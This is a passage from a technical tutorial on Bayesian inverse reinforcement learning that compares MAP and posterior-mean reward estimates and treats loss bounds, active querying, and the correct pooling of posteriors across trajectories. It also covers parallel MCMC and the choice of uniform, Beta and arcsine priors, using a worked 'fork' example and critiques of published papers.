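Ramachandran and Amir also claim too much about how to combine losses from different starting states. They say that the mean-reward policy is best under every norm, whether the apprentice adds up the losses or counts only the largest. Their proof works for the sum, but the claim can fail for the largest loss. Suppose two reward functions are equally probable, and from one starting state the apprentice is bound to lose 3 under the second. From another starting state, it must risk losing either 1 under the first or 1.2 under the second. The mean-reward policy risks 1, because that loss is smaller on average.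 If only the largest loss counts, risking 1.2 is better, because the apprentice would lose it only under the second reward function, where it already loses 3.

The other condition is that the apprentice is risk-neutral. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that the best expected return may not be enough where errors are dangerous. In the fork, A is worth 0.20 on average over the worst tenth of the posterior, while B is always worth 0.5, so a cautious apprentice could reasonably take B after watching the demonstrator take A.

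*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* measures this trade-off in 100 random gridworlds with five short demonstrations each. Scores run from 0 for a random policy to 100 for the optimal policy under the true reward, although averages over the posterior can exceed 100. Planning for the mean scored 112.1 on average and 59.9 in the worst tenth of the posterior, using posterior samples from ValueWalk, a method the researchers treat as ground truth. Planning for the worst tenth scored 107.7 and 62.1. Caution therefore lowered the average by 4.4 points and raised the worst-tenth score by 2.2, a gain smaller than the standard error of either score. With the paper's own faster approximation to the posterior, caution lowered the average by 16.8 points and raised the worst-tenth score by 0.7. The small gains don't seem to justify the lower averages in these worlds, though none of them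 contained a catastrophe to avoid.

### An older algorithm as a MAP estimate

Instead of planning with the mean, earlier IRL algorithms picked one reward function by a heuristic. Ramachandran and Amir prove in their Theorem 2 that one of these, Ng and Russell's algorithm of 2000, returns the MAP estimate under a Laplace prior when the expert's policy is optimal and fully known. This prior has a sharp peak at zero, so it favours reward functions that are close to zero in most states.

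To see the connection, take the logarithm of the posterior:

log P(R | D) = log P(D | R) − (1/2σ) Σₛ |R(s)| + constant

where σ sets the width of the prior. Ng and Russell subtracted a multiple of the same sum of absolute rewards from their objective, to favour simple reward functions. Their penalty therefore does the job of a prior, and a heavier penalty corresponds to a narrower one.

The match is less clear for the likelihood. Ng and Russell's objective sums the gaps in Q-value between the expert's action and the next-best action in each state. The logarithm of a normalised Boltzmann likelihood is roughly linear in this gap when there are two actions and β times the gap is small, but not in general. Ramachandran and Amir give no proof, so it is safer to read the theorem as a close correspondence than as an identity.

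Without the gap term, the MAP estimate can be degenerate. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process* (2012) also assumes an optimal, fully observed policy, but only rules out reward functions under which that policy is not optimal. With a Gaussian prior, finding the MAP estimate is then a convex quadratic programme, which can be solved efficiently. But if the prior peaks at zero in every state, the estimate is a reward of zero everywhere.

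*MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2011) extends the correspondence to several other algorithms, including the maximum entropy method of Ziebart and colleagues, by replacing the Boltzmann likelihood with a different one for each algorithm. Most of the priors are uniform, and one is Gaussian. Users of these algorithms were therefore already relying on priors, whether or not they thought of them that way.

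### The case against the mean

Choi and Kim also argue that MAP is a better summary than the mean. They say the mean averages over the whole space of reward functions, including infinitely many that do not fit the behaviour, so it can produce a reward function whose optimal policy contradicts the demonstrations.

The example is a chain of five states, s₁ to s₅, with a discount factor of 0.9. Action a₁ moves the agent right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4. Action a₂ always takes it to s₁. The true reward is 0.1 in s₁, 1 in s₅ and 0 in the other states, so the optimal policy is to take a₁ everywhere. The observer sees the optimal action in every state and knows every reward except those in s₁ and s₅, which are both between 0 and 1. Each unknown reward has a Gaussian prior with standard deviation 1, centred on its true value.

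The optimal policy for the posterior mean takes a₂ in s₁. With a uniform prior, the mean gives a worse policy, which also takes a₂ in s₂. The MAP reward function gives the correct policy under both priors.

The mistake loses more than half of the value available from s₁. If an agent stays in place when it cannot move further along the chain, a₁ is optimal everywhere only when the reward in s₁ is at most about 26% of the reward in s₅. An agent that takes a₂ in s₁ never leaves and collects 0.1 per step, for a total value of 1, while the optimal policy is worth 2.14 from the same state.

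However, restricting the rewards to the range from 0 to 1 cuts off much of each Gaussian. The prior means are therefore about 0.47 for s₁ and 0.54 for s₅, not equal to the true rewards as Choi and Kim describe them. The observer starts out expecting the two ends of the chain to be almost equally rewarding, and has five observed actions from which to learn otherwise.

The posterior mean can contradict the demonstrations only because a Boltzmann observer thinks some of them may be mistakes. Linear inequalities define the set of reward functions that make a given policy optimal, so the set is convex and contains any average of its members. If the observer assumed that the demonstrator never errs, the whole posterior would lie inside this set, and so would its mean. If the demonstrator really is fallible, departing from the demonstrations may be the right decision, and Theorem 3 gives the conditions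 under which it is. In the example the demonstrator was perfect, so a higher β would have fixed the problem without giving up the mean.

Choi and Kim compare the two summaries directly in gridworlds divided into regions, with one unknown reward weight per region. Both methods used the same likelihood and the same ten trajectories of 50 steps. The results are averages over ten such data sets.

| Prior | Grid | Regions | Weight error, mean | Weight error, MAP | Value lost, mean | Value lost, MAP |
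|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 24 × 24 | 36 | 3.27 | 4.45 | 1.38 | 0.13 |
| Uniform | 24 × 24 | 144 | 5.67 | 8.46 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Uniform | 32 × 32 | 64 | 3.78 | 5.68 | 0.35 | 1.63 |
| Uniform | 32 × 32 | 256 | 7.89 | 10.50 | 2.24 | 1.34 |
| Gaussian | 24 × 24 | 36 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 2.21 | 0.16 |
| Gaussian | 24 × 24 | 144 | 1.36 | 1.30 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Gaussian | 32 × 32 | 64 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
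| Gaussian | 32 × 32 | 256 | 1.71 | 1.62 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

The paper calls MAP "consistently better" on both measures. That is true with the Gaussian prior, the distribution that generated the true weights, though the weight errors barely differ. With the uniform prior, MAP lost less value in three of the four cases but was further from the true weights in all four. The fork suggests that these weight errors were larger because a uniform prior does nothing to stop the MAP estimate from moving to the edge of the range.

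MAP has lower value losses overall than the posterior mean. This doesn't contradict Theorem 3, which applies to the exact mean of a posterior with the right rationality model. In these experiments, the demonstrators followed an optimal policy rather than a Boltzmann one, and the researchers estimated the mean from random samples. Sampling was so slow that they report no mean for the largest problems.

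The posterior mean and MAP can give similar estimates, as they did in a simulated car race. One driver, who liked speed, had true weights of 1 for reaching the goal and 0.1 for driving fast. The posterior mean gave 0.96 and 0.32, and MAP gave 1.00 and 0.29, so both roughly tripled the weight on speed. The driver reached the goal in 20.4 steps on average, the MAP policy in 24.8 and the mean policy in 33.0. For a second driver, who preferred to go slowly, both summaries led to the right policy.

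Ramachandran and Amir had already objected to MAP in 2007. They wrote that posteriors in IRL typically have several peaks, and that the highest one represents the distribution less well than the mean does. For their four-state agent, MAP would keep only one of the three explanations, while the mean would give some reward to s₁, s₂ and s₃, which is a sensible compromise for planning. The mean would be a strange result to report to a biologist, though, because none of the three explanations gives reward to all three states.

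These arguments favour planning with the posterior mean when the observer trusts the rationality model and can compute the mean accurately. If either condition fails, the MAP estimate is a reasonable fallback, provided the prior keeps it away from the edges.

### Bounding the loss

An apprentice can use the full posterior, but not a single estimate, to work out how badly its policy might do. In *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum draw reward functions from the posterior and calculate how much value a given policy would lose under each one. They sort the losses and read off the value at risk, a term from finance. The 95% value at risk is the smallest number that the loss has at least a 95% probability of not exceeding.

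In the fork, an apprentice that takes A loses nothing with probability 0.845, 0.2 with probability 0.108 and 0.4 with probability 0.048. Its 95% value at risk is therefore 0.2, and its 99% value at risk is 0.4. For an apprentice that takes B, both figures are 0.4.

With a limited number of samples, the observed percentile might be too low by chance, so Brown and Niekum move further up the sorted list of losses until they are 95% confident that they have passed the true percentile. In their gridworld runs, they kept 495 samples. The ordinary 95th percentile would be the 471st smallest loss, but their formula selects the 478th. They also fix the total size of the reward weights, since doubling every reward would double the loss.

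The bound was tested in 200 random 9 × 9 gridworlds with eight terrain features and perfect demonstrations. For policies from an earlier apprenticeship algorithm, the 95% bound averaged 0.94 after one demonstration and 0.13 after nine, and it exceeded the true loss 98% of the time. An older theoretical guarantee gave bounds of 142.59 and 47.53, and would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94. No policy in these worlds can lose more than 10, so the older figures are uninformative and the comparison favours the new method. The new bounds were also often four times tighter than a worst-case bound based on how often the policy and the demonstrator encounter each feature, which is a fairer comparison.

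A driving simulation shows why it helps to focus on probable rewards. From one demonstration of safe driving, the researchers bounded the loss of three policies: one that drove safely but preferred the right-hand lane, one that ignored other cars, and one that tried to hit them. The 95% bounds were 0.85, 1.09 and 2.44, which put the policies in the correct order. The worst-case bound was highest for the safe policy, because its lane preference differed from the demonstrator's and collisions were too rare to affect the feature counts much.

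The bound's accuracy depends on how accurate the posterior is. When the demonstrator acted at random 20% of the time, values of β up to 10 gave accurate bounds, but at β = 50 the bounds often fell below the true loss. The prior also affects the bound's accuracy. Brown and Niekum assumed a uniform prior, left others to future work, and drew the true reward weights at random from the set that the prior covers. The 98% figure therefore does not show how accurate the bound would be if the prior were wrong.

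### Asking where the risk is greatest

An apprentice can also use the posterior to decide which demonstration to ask for next. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) calculates the value at risk separately for each starting state, using the policy that is optimal for the MAP reward. The apprentice asks for a demonstration in the state with the highest value at risk, updates the posterior and repeats. It stops when the highest value at risk falls below a chosen threshold, such as 5% of the best achievable return. This method, ActiveVaR, also assumes a uniform prior.

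Earlier methods asked about the states where the robot was least certain of the demonstrator's action, but that uncertainty may not matter. In one of the paper's gridworlds, every route from the right-hand side crosses the same blue terrain, so learning how bad blue is would not change what the robot does there. The uncertainty-based method asked about this area twice, while ActiveVaR asked only once.

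In random 8 × 8 gridworlds, ActiveVaR reduced policy loss faster than the uncertainty-based method. When the robot showed a trajectory and asked a person to mark the good and bad parts, a method based on information gain learned more per question, but took 866 seconds to choose each one, compared with 0.01 seconds for ActiveVaR. ActiveVaR's advantage over random questions was modest when most states were informative. In a world with only a few useful starting states, random questions required 3.45 times as many demonstrations as ActiveVaR to bring the worst-case loss below 0.01.

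Bajgar and colleagues point out that a high risk at one starting state may come from a decision much later in the trajectory, where a question would be more useful. Their alternative chooses the question that should reveal most about whether the apprentice's own actions are right. In 10 × 10 gridworlds with only two starting states, a version that gave more weight to states the apprentice was likely to visit reached zero loss within 50 questions, while ActiveVaR did worse. When the agent could start anywhere in an 8 × 8 grid, the two methods performed about equally well. Each comparison used 16 random worlds.

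Their method also has a guarantee for Boltzmann-rational demonstrators, whereas earlier guarantees required perfect ones. It gives an upper bound on the expected number of demonstrations needed for the posterior probability of losing ε or more to fall to δ. The bound is very loose. For the fork, with ε and δ both at 0.1 and γ set to 0 because nothing follows the choice, it is about 2,270 visits. One choice of A leaves a 16% chance of such a loss, and a second would reduce it to 5%, which is already below δ.

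## Combining what several trajectories say

Suppose the agent returns to the fork twice more and takes exit A each time, so the observer now has three trajectories. We assume this observer starts out sceptical about A, because the most common mistake in combining trajectories has no effect under a uniform prior. The observer's prior is Beta(1, 3), which puts most of its probability on low values of θ. Dividing the range from 0 to 1 into five equal bins, one around each candidate, gives prior probabilities of 0.488, 0.296, 0.152, 0.056 and 0.008 for θ = 0.1 to θ = 0.9. The mean of this five-value prior is 0.26.

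### One prior, many likelihoods

Write D₁, …, Dₙ for the trajectories. Bayes' rule needs the probability of all of them together under a reward function R. If the trajectories are independent given R, this is the product of their separate likelihoods, and the posterior is

P(R | D₁, …, Dₙ) ∝ P(R) × P(D₁ | R) × … × P(Dₙ | R)

Every trajectory contributes a likelihood, but the prior appears only once because the observer started with only one set of beliefs. *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (Ellis, Wigness and colleagues, 2021) applies this rule to a ground robot that learns how much a person values terrains such as grass, asphalt and mud. The paper computes the posterior on a finite grid of possible reward weights, as in the fork example.

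The trajectories are independent only once R is known. The sceptical observer gives A a probability of 0.26 on the agent's first visit. After seeing the agent take A once, the observer raises this to 0.39 for the second visit, because the first choice was evidence about θ. The product rule still holds, since it requires independence only given θ.

The observer can also update after each trajectory, using the latest posterior as the next prior. The robot in the study by Carreno-Medrano and colleagues does this, and they note that it could update after every single action. For two trajectories,

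P(R | D₁, D₂) ∝ P(D₂ | R) P(R | D₁) ∝ P(D₂ | R) P(D₁ | R) P(R)

which is the same product as before. Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so the order of the trajectories doesn't matter either. If the agent takes A, A and then B, the sceptical observer's mean for θ goes from 0.26 to 0.392, 0.514 and 0.426. If the agent takes B first and then A twice, the mean goes to 0.213, 0.314 and again 0.426. Only the number of choices of each exit affects the final posterior.

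### Combining finished posteriors

Now suppose three observers each watch one visit. They all start from the Beta(1, 3) prior, and each sees the agent take A. They want to pool what they know, but they have kept only their posteriors. Bayes' rule lets them recover the likelihoods:

P(Dᵢ | R) = P(R | Dᵢ) P(Dᵢ) / P(R)

Put this into the product rule and drop the terms P(Dᵢ), which are the same for every reward function. The result is

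P(R | D₁, …, Dₙ) ∝ P(R | D₁) × … × P(R | Dₙ) / P(R)ⁿ⁻¹

Each of the n posteriors contains a copy of the prior, and the division removes all but one of these copies. The table shows the result if the observers forget to divide.

| θ | Prior | After one A | After three As, correct | After three As, plain product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.488 | 0.222 | 0.016 | 0.163 |
| 0.3 | 0.296 | 0.304 | 0.109 | 0.417 |
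| 0.5 | 0.152 | 0.290 | 0.359 | 0.363 |
| 0.7 | 0.056 | 0.156 | 0.413 | 0.057 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.027 | 0.103 | 0.000 |
| Mean | 0.260 | 0.392 | 0.596 | 0.363 |

The correct mean is 0.596, so an apprentice should take A. The plain product has a mean of 0.363, which ranks A below B. Each observer alone had a mean of 0.392, so pooling this way lowered the estimate of A even though all three observations favoured it.

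More visits do not correct the mistake if each one is turned into a separate posterior. Every choice of A then multiplies a candidate's weight by its likelihood and its prior probability, and the product of the two is largest at θ = 0.3. After 100 visits that all end in A, multiplying the posteriors gives θ = 0.3 a probability of 0.99, while the correct posterior puts almost all its probability on θ = 0.9. The error depends on the number of posteriors as well as the amount of data behind each. If the three observers had each watched 100 visits, two extra copies of the prior would hardly have mattered.

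The direction of the error depends on the prior. The arcsine prior favours both ends of the range, and after three choices of A the plain product gives a mean of 0.879 instead of 0.830. On a continuous range, the product of just two such posteriors cannot be scaled into a probability distribution, because the arcsine density rises to infinity at the ends and the area under the product is infinite. This problem does not appear in the fork example because it has only five bins.

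With a uniform prior, the mean is 0.784 whether or not the observers divide, because they would divide every candidate by the same number. Someone who tests a program only with a uniform prior can therefore miss the mistake until another user changes the prior.

The mistake is also easy to make when writing formulas. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2025) presents two methods for inferring what several agents want, and how much each cares about the others, from demonstrations by different groups. The posterior formula for one method includes the prior once. The printed formulas for the other put the prior on policies inside a product over trajectories and the prior on rewards inside a product over groups, so they count each prior repeatedly.

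Counting a Gaussian prior k times divides its standard deviation by √k. In the paper's cooking experiment, with about 333 trajectories per group, the formula would make the prior on policies about 18 times too narrow. The algorithm in the appendix adds each prior's contribution only once, so the error probably did not affect the results. It could have affected them, because the paper's methods recovered the rewards poorly when the Gaussian prior on rewards was too narrow or too wide.

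Observers who started from different priors can pool their posteriors by dividing each posterior by its own prior, multiplying the results, and multiplying by a single prior they agree on. This fails if one of them gave some reward function a prior probability of zero, because dividing zero by zero does not recover the likelihood.

Averaging the posteriors is another faulty shortcut. Identical posteriors average to the same posterior, so the mean stays at 0.392 whether the agent chooses A three times or three hundred. Averaging gives the belief of someone who picks one trajectory at random and ignores the rest. If the prior is uniform, averaging a posterior after A with a posterior after B gives a uniform distribution again, which undoes both updates. The product rule instead raises the probability of θ = 0.5 from 0.2 to 0.293, because an agent that takes each exit once is more likely to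 be indifferent.

### Splitting the data between machines

Statisticians face the same problem when a data set is too large for one computer. They often use Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of methods that represent a posterior by drawing random samples from it. Neiswanger, Wang and Xing (2013), in *Asymptotically Exact, Embarrassingly Parallel MCMC*, divide the data among M machines, which do not communicate while they draw their samples. Each machine works on a "subposterior":

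pₘ(R) ∝ P(R)^(1/M) × P(Dₘ | R)

The M fractional powers of the prior multiply to give one whole prior, so there are no extra copies of the prior to divide out afterwards. In the fork, raising the Beta(1, 3) probabilities to the power 1/3 flattens them. Each subposterior after one choice of A then has a mean of 0.553, and the product of the three has the correct mean of 0.596. The 0.553 is not anyone's belief about A. *Parallelizing MCMC with Machine Learning Classifier and Its Criterion* (2024) points out that the weakened prior is only a computational device and that the analyst's true prior stays the same.

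Posteriors are easy to multiply when each one is a list of five probabilities. When each machine instead returns samples from a continuous posterior, two sets of samples will almost never share a point, so we have to estimate a density from each set before we can multiply them.

The simplest method from Neiswanger and colleagues fits a Gaussian to each machine's samples and multiplies these Gaussians together. The product is also Gaussian. Its precision, the inverse of its variance, is the sum of the separate precisions, and its mean is the average of the separate means weighted by precision. This works well with plenty of data, since posteriors then usually approach a Gaussian, but it remains biased when they do not.

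A more flexible method puts a narrow Gaussian on every sample and multiplies together the curves this gives for each machine. The product approaches the true posterior as the number of samples grows, though slowly when there are many unknown rewards. With T samples from each of M machines, the product has T^M components, so 1,000 samples from each of three machines give a billion components. The researchers avoid listing them by running another MCMC sampler over the components. They also describe a compromise that multiplies the fitted Gaussian by a correction estimated from the samples.

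*Parallel MCMC Without Embarrassing Failures* (de Souza, Mesquita and colleagues, 2022) summarises another approach, consensus Monte Carlo, which takes a weighted average of samples from the subposteriors. Unlike averaging the posteriors, this makes the combined distribution narrower as evidence accumulates, because the average of three independent draws varies less than a single draw.

*Merging MCMC Subposteriors through Gaussian-Process Approximations* (2016) notes that combining batches by weighted averages is exact when each subposterior is Gaussian. The three subposteriors in the fork are not Gaussian. Each has a mean of 0.553, so any weighted average of their draws does too, and that is 0.043 too low.

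Sampling errors also carry over into the product, so if one machine's sampler misses a peak of the posterior, the combined answer loses that peak even if every other machine found it. If each of K machines misses a peak with probability ε, the probability that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − ε)^K, which is 64% for 20 machines and ε = 5%. (De Souza and colleagues print (1 − ε)^K, which is the probability that none does.) For the four-state agent, one machine that never found the explanation with the reward in s₂ would remove that explanation from the combined posterior.

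Combining subposteriors can also fail when no machine has missed a peak. If one machine's data are mostly choices of A and another's are mostly choices of B, their subposteriors overlap in the middle of the range, where neither has many samples. De Souza and colleagues let the machines exchange some of their samples, so that each can evaluate its own subposterior in regions that the others sampled. This requires an extra round of communication but addresses the cause of the failure.

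For IRL in a single environment, splitting the data often has little benefit. Most of the computation usually goes into finding the Q-values for a candidate reward function, and the same Q-values apply to every trajectory. Splitting is more useful when the trajectories come from different environments, since each environment needs its own planning.

### When trajectories are not independent

Even an observer who uses the prior correctly can count the same evidence several times. Suppose the agent compares the exits only on its first visit and then repeats its choice out of habit. Three choices of A then reflect one decision, so the sceptical observer's mean should be 0.392, not 0.596. If the agent repeats its previous choice half the time and decides afresh the other half, the correct mean is 0.461.

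The same concern applies within a long trajectory. Ramachandran and Amir's likelihood has one factor per action, so a 50-step trajectory contributes as many factors as 50 visits to the fork. This is reasonable if the agent makes a new decision at each step, with a separate chance of error each time. But a hiker who misreads the map once may take a hundred steps in the wrong direction, and an observer using this likelihood would treat them as a hundred separate signs that the hiker values whatever lies that way.

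An unknown β also links the trajectories. Villin and Dimitrakakis assume that all their agents share one β, but the formula for their first method averages the likelihood over β separately at every step, as if the agents drew a new value each time. Suppose the observer at the fork has a uniform prior over θ and thinks β is equally likely to be 1 or 20. After three choices of A, averaging over β separately for each choice leaves a 1.9% probability that A is worth less than B. If the agent has the same β throughout, the observer should multiply the three likelihoods before averaging, which gives 5.7%. The first figure is lower because separate averaging understates the chance that an erratic agent made all three choices.

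Corrections to a robot's movements provide a practical case of dependence. A person pushes the arm to a better path, watches the result and pushes again, so each correction starts from the last one. Hoegerman and Losey give a model for this in which the person weighs the reward of the new trajectory against its distance from the previous one. For K trajectories τ₁, …, τ_K,

P(τ₁, …, τ_K | R) ∝ exp(β Σᵢ [R(τᵢ) − ‖τᵢ − τᵢ₋₁‖²])

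where the sum starts at i = 2 and the normaliser covers every possible sequence of corrections. Under the independent model, the observer compares each corrected trajectory with everything the person could have demonstrated. A small nudge then looks like a claim that the nudged path is nearly ideal. Under the dependent model, the person may want the arm to go much further but prefer to move it a little at a time.

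The distance term does not depend on R, so it is the same in the numerator for every candidate reward function. It changes the inference through the normaliser, where it gives more weight to sequences of small corrections. In their study with ten users, the researchers approximated this normaliser by randomly displacing points along the robot's initial trajectory.

Each person taught a robot arm three tasks: pressing a button while avoiding an obstacle, offering someone coffee and then moving away, and pushing a box. For each task, they gave one set of corrections for each of three reward functions. Before each set, they watched the robot perform the ideal motion. The researchers then used both models to infer the reward function from the same corrections.

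Modelling the dependence lowered the error in the inferred reward weights (F(1, 29) = 10.1). The paper reports p < 0.001, but these figures give a p-value of about 0.004, which is still good evidence of an effect. The 29 degrees of freedom suggest that the analysis treated 30 person-task pairs as separate units. Those pairs come from only ten people, so they are not fully independent either, and the true uncertainty may be larger.

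The result makes sense, since participants often seemed to use one correction to fix mistakes in the previous one. It supports modelling dependence when people revise their own earlier input, but we can't infer from it how much dependence to expect between complete demonstrations that someone gives from scratch.

### Evidence from different environments

Trajectories from different environments can be evidence about the same reward function. The observer computes each likelihood in the environment where the trajectory occurred and multiplies the likelihoods as before. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) applies this to reward functions that engineers write by hand. An engineer usually looks for one function that works in every training environment, but a change that fixes the robot's behaviour in one environment often spoils it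 in another. In the paper's method, independent reward design, the engineer writes a separate function for each environment and the robot combines them.

The robot treats each of these functions as a proxy, meaning an observation of the true reward function. Let τᵢ be the best trajectory in environment i according to the proxy written for it. The probability that the designer writes this proxy is

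P(proxy i | R, environment i) = exp(βR(τᵢ)) / Zᵢ(R)

so designers tend to choose proxies that lead to good behaviour under the true reward function R. The normaliser Zᵢ(R) covers all the proxies the designer could have written. The robot multiplies these likelihoods by a single prior and plans with the posterior mean.

A proxy affects the numerator only through the trajectory it produces. If an environment contains no vase, the designer's weight on vases there does not affect the robot's behaviour, so the observer learns nothing from it. Averaging the designers' weights directly would include this arbitrary number.

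Ratner and colleagues tested the method with 30 people in gridworlds and 60 people who set the reward for a simulated robot arm that had to move around a table, a vase and a person. Participants adjusted sliders until the robot's behaviour matched a trajectory on the screen, either for one environment at a time or for all at once. Averaged over the two studies, designing the rewards separately took 51.4% less time, and the resulting reward functions had 69.8% less regret in new environments.

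Part of that improvement could have come from the Bayesian inference instead of the separate designs. To check, the researchers also treated the single, jointly designed reward function as evidence and computed a posterior from it. This reduced joint design's regret in the gridworlds, but separate design still did significantly better in both studies.

In further gridworld experiments, the method had the clearest advantage when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant terrain types. With only two, the trade-offs were easy under either method, and with all five, each separate design was as complicated as the joint one. Regret was also lower when few reward functions could produce the desired trajectory in an environment. Such environments were harder to design for, but a proxy that succeeded in one was more likely to be close to the true reward function. The time saved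 was significant with five environments but not with three, seven or nine.

The participants could see the target trajectory, so they did not have to decide what they wanted. In ordinary design work, someone who misunderstands the task might repeat the mistake in every environment. The model also assumes that the designer chooses each proxy without regard to the others, but a person who has just set the sliders for one environment may well start the next with similar settings. The robot would then count one misunderstanding as several independent pieces of evidence, as with the habitual agent at the fork.

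## Uniform and Beta priors compared

Two observers can apply Bayes' rule correctly to the same three choices of exit A and still reach different estimates of θ. The posterior mean is 0.596 with a sceptical Beta(1, 3) prior and 0.784 with a uniform prior. This difference comes entirely from the prior, so an observer needs a reason for choosing one prior over another.

### The advice from 2007

Ramachandran and Amir choose the prior to suit the problem. When the observer has no other information, they treat the reward in each state as an independent draw from one common distribution. They justify this by the principle of maximum entropy, which is to pick the distribution that assumes least beyond the known facts. A completely agnostic observer can use a uniform distribution from −Rmax to Rmax in every state, where Rmax is the largest reward considered possible. *Sequential Anomaly Detection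 using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Oh and Iyengar, 2019) also suggests a uniform prior when only the range of the rewards is known.

Planning problems, such as finding a route to a destination, get different advice. Ramachandran and Amir expect most states in such problems to have low or negative rewards and a few, the goals, to have high ones. They propose a Beta distribution with peaks at both ends of the range, and print its density as

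1 / √[(r/Rmax)(1 − r/Rmax)]

This is missing a constant, because the area under the curve from 0 to Rmax is πRmax instead of 1. To see which Beta distribution it is, write x for r/Rmax. The general Beta(a, b) density is

x^(a−1) (1 − x)^(b−1) / B(a, b)

where B(a, b) is the number that makes the area 1. The printed formula has both exponents equal to −1/2, so a and b are both 1/2, and B(1/2, 1/2) is π. The proposal is therefore Beta(1/2, 1/2), the arcsine prior, named after its cumulative probability, (2/π) arcsin √x.

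The missing constant doesn't matter when an observer compares two reward functions under the same prior, because it cancels. The range is a bigger problem, because the formula works only for rewards between 0 and Rmax, although the argument for it mentions negative rewards and the uniform prior in the same paper starts at −Rmax. An observer who wants to allow negative rewards has to use x = (r + Rmax) / (2Rmax) instead.

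### Few goals or many

The arcsine prior does not fit its stated purpose. It is symmetric, so an observer who adopts it expects as many states near the top of the range as near the bottom. The table shows the expected number of states, out of 100, in each part of the range under several Beta priors.

| Prior | Bottom tenth | Middle eight tenths | Top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), uniform | 10.0 | 80.0 | 10.0 |
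| Beta(1/2, 1/2), arcsine | 20.5 | 59.0 | 20.5 |
| Beta(2, 2) | 2.8 | 94.4 | 2.8 |
| Beta(1, 3) | 27.1 | 72.8 | 0.1 |
| Beta(0.05, 0.5) | 83.7 | 13.3 | 3.1 |

Under the arcsine prior, a 100-state maze has about 20 goals, twice as many as under the uniform prior. The arcsine prior would suit a world in which states are mostly either good or bad, with little in between.

A skewed Beta makes high rewards rare. Under Beta(1, 3), only one state in eight is worth more than half the maximum. But the density falls to zero at the maximum, so goal states, with rewards near the maximum, are almost impossible. A prior that gives many poor states and a few excellent ones needs both parameters below 1, which puts a peak at each end of the range. The parameter *a* must also be much smaller than *b*, so that most of the probability is in the lower peak. Beta(0.05, 0.5) meets both conditions and is much closer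 to the description of a planning problem than the density printed in the 2007 paper.

Even then, the observer controls only the average number of goals. With 100 independent draws from Beta(0.05, 0.5), there is a 4% chance that no state's reward falls in the top tenth of the range. An observer who knows that the agent has exactly one destination can build this into the prior directly. The Bayesian IRL baseline in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) gives each possible goal a reward function that rewards only reaching that goal, and makes all the goals equally probable. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025), which is about preparing an agent for tasks it has not yet met, uses a similar prior with a single random goal state. It also describes a looser version that draws the number of goals, then their locations, then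 a positive or negative weight for each.

The baseline also uses a uniform prior, but over goals instead of reward values. An observer who calls a prior uniform therefore has to say what it is uniform over.

### Uniform on which scale?

The problem remains when there is only one unknown number. Suppose a reward function has two features with weights cos φ and sin φ, so that the weight vector always has length 1. This is a common way to fix the scale of the rewards. An observer who knows only that both weights are non-negative might make the angle φ uniform between 0 and π/2. The second feature's share of the squared length is x = sin²φ, and

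P(sin²φ ≤ x) = P(φ ≤ arcsin √x) = (2/π) arcsin √x

which is the arcsine distribution. Someone who is agnostic about the angle therefore has an arcsine prior on the share, while someone who is agnostic about the share has a uniform one. Both could say that they have assumed nothing.

An observer might just as reasonably be agnostic about how often the agent takes A at the fork as about θ. If that frequency is uniform over the values it can have when θ is between 0 and 1, the prior on θ peaks in the middle. After one choice of A, the mean of θ is 0.619 under this prior, 0.659 under a uniform prior on θ, and 0.706 under the arcsine prior. Maximum entropy does not settle which prior to use, because the entropy of a continuous distribution also depends on the scale on which the variable is measured.

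A prior that is vague about each state's reward can also be quite definite about the average reward. If the rewards of 100 states are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, their average lies within 0.06 of 0.5 with 95% probability.

*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* raises a similar objection about policies. The paper proves that, in some environments, drawing reward functions uniformly from a bounded cube makes some policies more likely to be optimal than others. This result applies to perfect demonstrators, and the paper proves a corresponding one for Boltzmann-rational demonstrators.

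The earlier example with three end points shows how this happens. An agent can turn left to one end point, or turn right to a junction with two more. There are four deterministic policies, because each one also specifies what the agent would do at the junction. If the three rewards are independent and uniform, each end point has a 1/3 chance of being the best. The two policies that turn left therefore have probability 1/6 each, and the two that turn right have 1/3 each. Replacing the uniform distribution with any other continuous one, including any Beta, gives the same four numbers, because only the order of the rewards matters.

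Whether this is a fault depends on what the observer doesn't know. According to the paper, an uninformative prior should make every deterministic policy equally probable. But someone who thinks any of three restaurants could be the agent's favourite should expect it to turn towards the two on the right more often than not.

To remove the imbalance, the paper replaces the cube with a set of reward functions that limits the value of each state under optimal behaviour and how much worse any action can be than the best one. A uniform prior over this set gives all deterministic policies equal probability, and the mean reward then has a simple formula. For a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, it is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of each action's probability to that of the most common action in the same state. At a fork where the agent takes A 88% of the time, A gets 0 and B gets −2, and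 this gap of 2 is β times the true difference of 0.4.

The new set depends on the environment, and the balance between policies may not hold in a different one. The paper accepts this and treats the prior as a mathematical tool, not a belief about the demonstrator. This is reasonable for an apprentice with demonstrations from a single environment. However, an observer who watches the same agent in two environments would have two different priors for one reward function, but Bayes' rule uses only one.

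Statisticians can also choose a prior that does not depend on the scale by deriving it from the likelihood. Harold Jeffreys proposed making the density proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how much an observation reveals about the unknown quantity. If the unknown quantity is a probability and the data are successes and failures, his rule gives Beta(1/2, 1/2), the arcsine prior. This is a good reason to use the arcsine prior for such a probability, but not for θ. At the fork, the rule gives θ a density proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the agent takes A. This density is highest at θ = 0.5 and lowest at the ends, the opposite of the arcsine shape.

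### The range is also a claim about errors

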